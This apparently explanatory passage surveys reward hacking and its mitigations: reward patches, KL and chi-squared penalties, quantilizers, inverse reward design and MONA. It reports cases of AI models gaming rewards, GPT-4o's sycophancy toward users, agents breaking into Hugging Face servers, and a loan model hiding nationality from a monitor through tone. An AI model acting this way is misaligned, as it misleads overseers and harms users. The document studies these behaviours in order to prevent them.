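The comparison with courts also fails because of the number of cases. Courts can examine disputes slowly because most people behave well enough to stay out of court. A training run produces far too many attempts for that, so software has to judge nearly all of them, and an agent can learn to fool it. A lawsuit also has an opposing lawyer who looks for holes in a party's story, while a training run has nobody in that role unless the developers add one.

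Schneier is more sceptical about norms in general, and considers systems based on flexible norms easier to exploit than systems with rigid rules because they leave more room for interpretation. The airline case counts somewhat against this, since a broad statement of purpose stopped what the narrower wording had let through. But Opus 4.5 had nothing to gain from a convenient interpretation in that case, whereas Mythos 5 did when it argued that the maintainer it was attacking was not a real person. An agent in that position may use the room for interpretation to excuse an exploit.

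## Rewriting the reward function

The company that trains an agent normally controls the reward function, even when other people control the software, the chips and the laws. Changing the reward function may take only a few lines of code, but the new reward is usually a proxy too and can have its own exploits.

### Patches to scores and tests

In one of the cases that Lehman and colleagues collected, Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. The creatures that evolved were around 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally a tall tower evolved that scored well by standing still. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground, so a tower gained nothing by standing still. Some creatures then evolved a few large blocks on top of a long,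 thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times better, and Krcah discovered the reason only by watching them.

Both scores tracked a single point on the body. A real jump lifts the whole body off the ground at once, so Krcah could have measured the height of whichever block was lowest at each moment. A somersault would then have earned little more than the height of the initial kick. Another exploit might still have evolved, but this score would have dealt with both towers and somersaults.

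GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them, and its fitness function counts how many tests the changed program passes. When MIT Lincoln Lab tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only whether the output was in order, and GenProg passed them by making the program return an empty list. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched target files. One program deleted the files, which gave it and all its rivals perfect scores. In a third project, the researchers limited processor time, so GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time.

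According to Lehman and colleagues, researchers eventually stopped all these exploits by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour. Some of the fixes were therefore action constraints, such as a ban on deleting files. But the sorting case shows why a reward patch can work very well. A correctly sorted list is in order and contains exactly the same items as the original. A grader that checks both conditions on new lists leaves little to exploit, because the programmer wants nothing else from the output.

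Designers rarely have such a complete definition, and sometimes they have a reasonable one but reward something else. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher than human players'.

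A bonus for finishing works only if it makes finishing worth more than circling. Suppose circling earns 10 points a second, and a boat that finishes the course collects 500 points on the way. In a two-minute episode, circling earns 1,200 points, so the bonus has to exceed 700. In a ten-minute episode, circling earns 6,000 points, so the bonus has to exceed 5,500. OpenAI proposed learning from human demonstrations, asking people to rate the agent's behaviour, or inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games. It pointed out that an inferred reward could be wrong too. An agent might learn from ordinary racing games that leaving the road does little harm, then apply that lesson where leaving the road is dangerous.

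### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Language models often get their reward from several sources at once, and a new source can undo the effect of an old one. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

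A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. Let R₁ be the main signal, R₂ the user ratings and w the weight on the main signal, so that the total reward is wR₁ + (1 − w)R₂. Suppose that flattery lowers R₁ by 2 points and raises R₂ by 3. Flattery then changes the total by

−2w + 3(1 − w) = 3 − 5w

Flattery lowers the reward by one point at w = 0.8 and raises it by half a point at w = 0.5. These numbers are invented, but they show how a reward can become exploitable even when every part looks sensible.

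OpenAI's pre-launch checks missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, users in a small trial seemed to like the model, and no evaluation specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Late on Sunday, April 27, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

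The rollback replaced the model instead of correcting the reward. This was probably more dependable than adding a penalty for flattery, because OpenAI already knew how the old version behaved. But it lost any improvements from the update and didn't resolve how to use the ratings safely. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who thought any use of thumbs-up data was risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong. OpenAI considers the ratings often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

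OpenAI first promised, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to refine its training techniques and system prompts. It later said it would also test for sycophancy before launches and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. Most of these changes should help OpenAI notice a bad reward sooner, but someone still has to design a better one.

Detection can also come too late for the next model. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* explains that a reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured creature metaphors. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company retired the personality in March 2026, removed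 the faulty reward and filtered the training data. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Correcting a reward does not by itself fix models and data that the old reward has already shaped, so the same delay could let a harmful habit into a new model.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Krcah's patch led to an exploit that looked different from the first. Often, though, the next exploit is almost the same as the last. AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy problem. Suppose the warehouse robot now has a slower scanner. An honest shift still earns 10 points. Scanning one parcel over and over earns 30, alternating between two earns 29, and rotating among three earns 28, because fetching each extra parcel takes time. The owner notices the robot rescanning one parcel and subtracts 25 points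 from any shift spent that way.

| Plan | Original reward | With a penalty of 25 on rescanning one parcel | With pay only for each parcel's first scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load ten parcels | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rescan one parcel | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Alternate two parcels | 29 | 29 | 2 |
| Rotate three parcels | 28 | 28 | 3 |

The penalty makes the first exploit earn less than honest work, but the robot can switch to alternating two parcels and lose only one point. Honest work would earn the most only if the owner penalised all three exploits and there were no fourth worth more than 10. The penalty also works only if the grader detects the exploit often enough. If the grader detects the robot rescanning one parcel with probability p, that exploit earns 30 − 25p on average, which is less than 10 only when p is greater than 0.8.

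Rewarding only first scans works better because it requires each point to come from a different parcel, and all three exploits break that rule. It also prevents a robot from earning extra points by scanning the same four parcels in rotation, which the owner may never have seen. The new reward is still a proxy, though. A robot that scans parcels and drops them beside the truck might save enough time to scan 12 in a shift, which would earn it 2 points more than a robot that loads them. The owner would then need to test for loading as well. But this exploit gains far fewer points than the old ones, so an agent has less reason to look for it.

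Whether a list of penalties can work depends on the task. Noughts and crosses has only nine squares, so a designer can list every opening move they dislike. Chess has far too many positions to list, but its rules define winning exactly, so a designer can reward wins without adding penalties. Penalties become unreliable when the agent searches widely for reward, nobody can list its options, and the reward doesn't fully capture what the designer wants. Coding agents that went to GitHub once the project history was clean were in roughly this position.

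Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko faced similar patches in a naval wargame tournament in the early 1980s. The organisers changed the rules to stop one of its tactics, in which damaged warships swapped places with fuel ships in the rear. By Lenat's account, the new rules created more loopholes than they closed. One loophole let a damaged ship sink itself to avoid slowing down the fleet.

Researchers call a problem patch-resistant when they expect simple fixes to move it elsewhere instead of solving it. The label depends on what people know how to do at the time. Someone who banned GenProg's wrong outputs one by one, starting with the empty list, might have needed a great many bans. Tests that cover the definition of sorting reject all of those outputs, so separate bans are no longer needed.

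### Learning what the patches have in common

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested that an agent could generalize from a list of patches. In his example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and the owner adds another rule. The robot could treat these rules as examples, rather than obey each one literally, and work out what they have in common, presumably that it should not break vases. Ideally, it would also infer unlisted restrictions, even quite different ones.

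People often generalise from examples. A child whose grandfather shouts at them for breaking a white vase learns not to break blue ones either. But a set of examples usually fits more than one rule. Suppose the warehouse owner has penalised the exploits with one and two parcels. The robot could infer "never count a parcel twice", which makes honest work the best plan. It could also infer "handle at least three parcels in a shift", which fits both examples and lets it earn 28 points by rotating three. If the robot chooses the interpretation itself and training rewards it for points, training will favour the second rule. It would be safer for a separate system to learn the rule without the robot's influence. Armstrong also worried that an agent might learn to manipulate the person who writes the patches.

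Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) tested a method of this kind in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They replace the designer's proxy reward R with R + g, where g is a correction that a neural network learns to compute for each step the agent takes. In each round, they train a policy on the current reward and compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. A judge picks the better of two complete recordings, and they adjust g to fit the judge's choices.

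Many different corrections would fit the same choices, so the method uses two soft constraints to select one. Where the original proxy agrees with the judge, the correction g should stay close to zero. Where they disagree, g should lower the reward for the behaviour that the judge rejected and leave the reward for the other unchanged. This suits most exploits, which arise because a proxy gives too much reward to bad behaviour. The method relaxes both constraints over time in case the proxy has other faults.

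The team used four tasks that earlier researchers had chosen because their proxy rewards are prone to exploits. In a traffic task, for example, the proxy rewards a high average speed, and self-driving cars exploit it by blocking a slip road so that slower traffic can't join the motorway. The others involve pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and a grid of tomatoes that need watering. The repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference policy in all four tasks. Repairing the reward also matched or beat the alternative methods, including learning a reward from scratch, and generally needed fewer comparisons.

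This is good evidence that a designer can repair a reward without listing every exploit. The repaired rewards also worked for new policies trained from different random starting points. Longer training on the repaired reward did no harm in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but it eventually made the results worse in the insulin task. The insulin repair therefore failed the fourth test in the first section, which is whether a repair holds under a stronger optimiser.

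The judge in these experiments was also unusually good, because it was a simulation that chose between recordings using the true reward R*, with some random error. A real judge doesn't have R* and may make the same mistake every time, like the judges who saw the robot hand from only one angle. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested extra random noise, but random errors tend to average out, unlike mistakes that judges share.

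They also prove that once further repairs stop changing the policy, that policy does at least as well on R* as the reference policy. The proof assumes, among other things, that the judge makes no mistakes and compares every pair of recordings that the two policies can produce. Even under these assumptions, the proof guarantees only that the repaired reward ranks those two policies correctly, so a different policy could still exploit the repaired reward.

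### Bonuses that leave the ranking alone

Designers also change rewards to help agents learn faster. An agent that earns points only at the end of a long task may wander for a long time before it earns any, so designers add small rewards for progress. This practice, called reward shaping, can create new exploits. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

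In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a type of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the bicycle is to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over the first two steps, from s₀ to s₁ to s₂, the discounted bonuses add up to

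[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The two terms with Φ(s₁) cancel, and the same happens at every later step. After T steps the total bonus is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If γ is less than 1 and the task goes on indefinitely, the first term approaches zero. If γ equals 1, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. The remaining bonus, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's expected reward therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

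Klassen applies this to a small version of the bicycle problem, with γ = 1. Most moves cost 1 point, and the move into the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for each forward move, a step forward earns 2 and a step back costs 1. The bicycle then gains a point every time it goes forward and back, so it can keep earning points without reaching the goal. If the positions along the road instead have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still earns 2, but a step back also loses the 3 points, so it costs 4. Going forward and back then costs 2 points, the same as with no bonus.

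The theorem has practical limits. If training stops at a time limit, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on the state the agent ends in, so the designer has to set that final potential to zero too. The theorem also doesn't cover how quickly the agent learns. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that how much the bonus helps depends on the agent's initial estimates and on the other rewards, and that shifting all the potentials can make the bonus more effective.

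More importantly, a potential-based bonus can't repair an exploit. The designer has to make honest work rank above the exploit, and the theorem guarantees that the bonus leaves the ranking unchanged. In the first version of the warehouse, rescanning one parcel earned 48 points and honest work earned 10. A potential for getting closer to the truck would add the same amount to both, so rescanning would still earn 38 more. Similarly, a potential for progress round the course would leave the CoastRunners boat in its lagoon.

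### What the impossibility proofs assume

A proxy reward that is safe for one set of policies can be hackable for a larger set. In the cleaning example from Skalse and colleagues, an owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. This is safe if the robot can only choose whether or not to clean each room, but not if it can also clean rooms with some probability. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, then earns 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward, while always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The proxy is hackable because it ranks these two policies in the opposite order from the true reward.

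The general proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is a sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. These weights are the policy's visit counts, so each reward function defines a direction in the space of visit counts. Let u be the proxy's direction and u* the true reward's, both of length 1, with an angle θ between them. If the directions differ, a small step along u − u* raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, each in proportion to 1 − cos θ. When policies can vary in every direction, some pair of them differs by such a step. The same is true if the designer considers only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

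For finite sets of policies, where non-trivial unhackable proxies exist, the theorem's proof shows how to find one. It starts from the true reward and gradually changes it towards a reward that reverses the order of some pair of policies. A pair must tie before its order reverses, and the reward at the first tie can serve as the proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this theorem, which fails if all the visit counts lie on one line, because a reward can then only rank the policies in one order, in the reverse order or as all equal.

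This is of limited use to a designer, because the construction starts from the true reward, which the designer doesn't have. Finite sets also describe trained agents poorly. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so there are only finitely many neural networks of a given size. But there are so many, with such small differences between them, that a safe proxy might have to be almost identical to the true reward.

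Skalse and colleagues assume that policies can be random and vary gradually, which is close to true of real systems. But training on a hackable reward may never find the exploit, and their definition treats a trivial reversal in how the proxy and true rewards rank policies the same as a disastrous one. In 2022 they wrote that developers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice by taking some care, a claim that would be harder to make after the incidents of 2026.

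The proofs give no reason to prefer repairing the environment either. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that an inaccurate simulator has essentially the same problem on large sets of policies, even with a perfect reward. The conditions behind the positive result for finite sets of policies are not enough for simulators. The paper does derive a planning horizon within which a weaker guarantee holds.

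*Consequences of Misaligned AI* examines how much harm follows when a reward leaves out something people care about. Its example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Attention is limited, so the squares of these quantities can add up to at most 100. The designer rewards only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

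Suppose the four values start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 and can't fall below zero. As the system raises the first two at the expense of the others, the values pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5 and end at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. The proxy rises from 2 to 10 and then to 14.1. True utility rises from 16 to 20 and then falls to 14.1, below where it began. Because both rose at first, a designer who looked only at the early results would have had no reason to change the reward.

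The paper proves that, under certain conditions, optimising any fixed reward that omits something of value will eventually do unlimited harm. Increasing one good thing far enough must reduce others, and the losses must come to outweigh the gains. At least one omitted value must also be able to fall very low. The loss in the example is modest because none of its omitted values can. The system must also keep optimising until the proxy is as high as it can go.

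Nearly all reward functions omit something of value, and most systems face trade-offs. But developers usually stop training well before the proxy reaches its maximum, and they revise their rewards. How low an omitted value can fall depends on what the agent has access to. A model that only writes answers can do less damage in a single step than an agent that can reach other companies' servers.

The same paper shows that repeatedly revising the reward can work if, at each stage, designers reward whatever matters most at the margin. In the example, they start by rewarding revenue and engagement, which are both at 1. When all four values reach 5, all matter equally at the margin, and the designer should stop, with utility at 20. A second approach, a precursor to penalties on side effects, requires the system to leave everything outside its reward unchanged.

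Revising the reward works only if people can see all four values and the system changes slowly enough for them to react. OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update within days, but its measurements had missed the problem and the update had already reached users. The proof also assumes that the system sacrifices an omitted value only when it gains proxy reward in return. Without this assumption, the best guarantee in the theoretical model comes from switching the system off at once. The agents that broke into Hugging Face violated this assumption, because the intrusion earned them no extra reward.

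## Limiting how hard an imperfect reward is optimised

In the content-recommendation example, true utility rose at first and fell only because the system kept optimising the same reward. Stopping the system at the peak would have prevented the decline without a better reward. Several methods similarly leave the flawed reward in place and try to keep the policy from optimising it far enough to exploit its worst errors. They suit a designer who suspects that a reward has loopholes but can't say where they are.

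### A penalty for leaving the starting policy

The most common version comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model of people's preferences (a reward model) supplies the reward. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the language model they started with, so training maximises

E[R] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

E[R] is the average proxy reward under the new policy π, and π₀ is the starting policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two policies differ. The coefficient β sets how many points of reward one unit of divergence costs. For a choice among possible answers x,

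KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x))

The sum is zero if the policies are identical, and it grows when π often gives answers that π₀ rarely gives. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If 0.1% of the starting model's answers use an exploit and the new policy always uses it, the divergence is log(1,000), or about 6.9 nats.

The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(R/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. An exploit that scores G points more than an honest answer therefore has its odds multiplied by e^(G/β), so the penalty is less effective against exploits with a larger reward advantage. For example, if β is 1 and the exploit's original probability is 0.1%, its probability rises to only 2% when G is 3, but to 96% when G is 10.

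### How far is too far

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies using either reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, or best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is kept.

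With both methods the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the team fitted the gold reward with

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at d = a/b, where the divergence is four times what it was at the peak. The team chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then used it to correctly predict the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

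Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, which is weak evidence that a divergence limit can be reused on a larger model.

Gao and colleagues found that, at any given KL divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty had no higher gold reward than policies trained without one. The penalty worked like stopping training early and did not steer the policy away from the proxy's errors. They warned that this finding might depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so a divergence limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other.

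These were small models by current standards, but later work found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. It found that these methods also overoptimise, and that the formula for reinforcement learning fits their results too, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward.

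Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy can usefully go with a given amount of preference data. They assume that true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy within K nats of its starting point can then gain at most

K/t + tσ²/2

for every positive number t. The best choice of t turns this into σ√(2K), so doubling the possible gain takes four times the divergence. A similar argument gives a second ceiling that grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons in the data. Whichever ceiling is lower applies, so K should grow only about as fast as log M.

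In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues increased M, the amount of data, from 600 to 300,000. Their rule justifies only log(500), or about 6.2, extra nats for this 500-fold increase. For the smallest proxy, the √(log M) curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so these results support sharply diminishing returns more strongly than they support the exact curve. The experiments also used a gold model instead of people, and selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy.

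### Rare errors that cost almost nothing to exploit

A KL limit depends on large errors in the proxy reward being very rare. The proxy reward can be written as R = R* + X, where R* is the true reward and X is the error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses the case where X is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

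For example, suppose the proxy overrates a fraction 1/x² of the starting policy's answers by at least x points. A new policy that raises this fraction to 10/x, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least about 10 points of average proxy reward, whatever the value of x. At x = 1,000, it gives such answers 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.08 nats. At x = 1,000,000, the divergence is only about 0.00015 nats. The true reward need not have improved at all in either case. If the starting fraction were e^(−x) instead, the same gain at x = 1,000 would require a divergence of nearly 10 nats.

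Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that when the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policy has an average reward as high as you like and a divergence from the starting policy as small as you like. They also prove that if the reward's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. They doubt that real errors are independent of the true reward.

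Training might not find the bad policies. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely grow together. The two open reward models they tested also looked mostly light-tailed. When they searched for text that one of the models scored too highly, the best example was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would increase divergence by 13 nats and reward by less than 0.03 points.

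The theorem doesn't apply to rewards with an upper limit, such as the pass-or-fail tests used for coding agents, but these tests are still easy to exploit. If rewards run from 0 to 1, an exploit's odds can grow under the penalty by a factor of up to e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

### A penalty that rises faster

Laidlaw and colleagues change the penalty in two ways. First, they compare how often the two policies reach each situation, as well as what they do there. In the insulin task from the previous section, a policy can give slightly less insulin than usual at every step. Its actions look close to normal care, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

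Second, they replace KL with the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)²/μ₀(s, a) − 1

where μ(s, a) is the share of time that the new policy spends in state s taking action a, and μ₀ is the same for the starting policy. If an exploit goes from 0.1% of behaviour to all of it, KL is 6.9 and χ² is 999. If it starts at one in a million, KL only doubles, while χ² rises to 999,999. In the heavy-tailed example above, χ² stays near 100 however large x becomes, so the exploit no longer gets cheaper. With an even heavier tail it would.

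The paper also proves a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the starting policy, and measure each gain in standard deviations under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r)·(proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²))

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. At χ² = 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. At χ² = 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may fall. To use the formula, a designer must estimate r, which requires some information about the true reward.

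Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties on five tasks. The table shows the true reward, where higher is better.

| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
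| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up well below its starting point. Both penalties prevented that collapse, but the usual one barely changed the result in the pandemic task and slightly worsened it in the insulin task. The new one captured 86% of the available improvement for insulin and only 11% for the pandemic. (For a chatbot that gives a single answer, comparing situations adds nothing, so only the switch to χ² matters there.)

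These figures somewhat overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because the team reported results for the coefficient that scored best on the true reward, and a designer can't choose coefficients that way. However, the χ² penalty worked over a wider range of coefficients, so a designer's guess can be less accurate.

### Picking at random from the top few per cent

Another way to limit optimisation is to stop looking for the best action. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an agent called a quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed while working there. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the ways competent people do a task, ranks them by proxy reward, and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

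Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Keeping a fraction q and rescaling multiplies the probability of each surviving action by at most 1/q, and the other actions drop to zero. So for every action,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm an action does that the reward leaves out, with c(a) never negative. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions:

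Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q)·Σ D(a)c(a)

Expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be if the agent imitated the trusted distribution. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful or why.

Suppose exploits make up 0.1% of the trusted distribution. The last column below assumes that proxy scores follow a bell curve.

| Fraction kept | Largest possible share of exploits | Average proxy score, in standard deviations above the mean |
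|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.75 |
| 1% | 10% | 2.67 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 3.37 |

The worst case is realistic because exploits tend to score well, and so remain in the top fraction of actions that a quantilizer samples from. Narrowing that fraction from 10% to 1% improves performance by about 0.9 standard deviations but allows ten times as many exploits. Compared with an ordinary optimiser, which looks for the highest score, a cautious quantilizer gives up a lot of performance when the reward is right.

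Quantilization also needs a trusted distribution that rarely exploits the reward. The post *when to use quantilization* gives the intuition that a teacher may forget to mention some failures in a reward, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. By this standard, current language models would be a poor trusted distribution. The models in Thaman's benchmark exploited the original setup in 6.5% of runs, so if a quantilizer kept the top 10% of such runs, 65% of those it kept could be exploits.

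The bound weakens over long tasks if the agent makes a fresh choice at each step. With q = 10%, five such choices can make a particular sequence of actions 100,000 times more likely than under the starting distribution. Ranking whole plans restores the bound, but then the designer needs enough examples of whole plans. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Limiting harm also doesn't ensure any benefit. Kwa and colleagues show that if errors are independent of the true reward and have sufficiently heavy tails, stricter selection eventually brings the true reward back to the average of the starting distribution.

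Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three games with faulty rewards. The quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring human demonstrations. They beat an ordinary optimiser in all three games, including one where a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward and the optimiser leaned until it fell over. In the hopping game, a quantilizer using the top 1% of demonstrations (q = 1%) also did much better than imitation of all the demonstrations, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. Its dataset had 380 demonstrations, so the top 1% was about four.

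### Treating the reward as evidence

Quantilizers and divergence penalties use the reward as written but limit how hard the agent optimises it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead has the agent infer what the designer probably meant. A reward is good evidence of the designer's intent in the situations they had in mind while writing it, and weak evidence of their intent in any others.

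They model the designer as someone who tends to choose proxies that work well in the training environment. If the true reward is R*, the probability that the designer writes the proxy R is proportional to

exp(c·J(π_R, R*))

Here π_R is the behaviour that R produces in the training environment, and c measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The agent uses Bayes' rule to infer a probability for each possible R* from R. Two candidates for R* that assign the same rewards to everything in training fit the evidence equally well, even if they assign completely different rewards to something new.

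The experiment used simulated robots that had to reach a target and keep off the grass. The training maps contained only dirt, grass and targets, and the reward had no term for lava. The test maps were 5% lava. One robot followed the reward literally and often drove across the lava. The other inferred that lava could have any value, since no value would have changed its behaviour in training. It planned for the worst of the plausible rewards and mostly avoided the lava, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into the three known types.

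The same caution would make the robot avoid a pot of gold it had never seen before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that it would need to ask the designer questions. Their method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the designer need not be able to write these candidates as proxy rewards, but the agent must be able to assign them probabilities. This is manageable when the rewards cover a few kinds of terrain, but much harder when they must cover everything a coding agent might do.

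Inverse reward design has a more basic problem when the exploit already exists in training, because it assumes the owner chose the reward well for the training environment. If the warehouse robot can scan one parcel all day in that environment, it would conclude that the owner wants rescanning. The method is therefore better suited to loopholes that first appear after deployment.

### Rewarding one step at a time

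Some exploits need preparation. An agent does something early on that earns little by itself but makes a later reward easier to get. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits each action with the rewards that follow. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that credit. Their method, whose name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, trains each action to maximise only

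immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be later, made without seeing its results. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

In one experiment, a language model processed loan applications in two steps. It rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to lend using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. By design, nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

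With ordinary training, the model learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. It never mentioned nationality, but it described the finances of a Welsh applicant favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with suspicion, then used the tone to decide. The monitor saw the whole text and missed this. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality on an application made no difference to its decisions. The reward for the summary no longer depended on the decision that followed, so training did not reinforce putting a hidden signal in it.

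This is a strong result because the overseer never had to detect the exploit, but it depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. The exploit came back when the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish each application and used the resulting score as the approval, because the summary's tone also influenced the frozen copy.

MONA doesn't help with exploits that take a single step, such as hard-coding the expected test answers into a program. It also rules out good strategies that the overseer wouldn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring was enough. Their experiments with language models had only two steps, so they provide limited evidence about agents that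 work for hours.

### Adjustments that left the exploits in place

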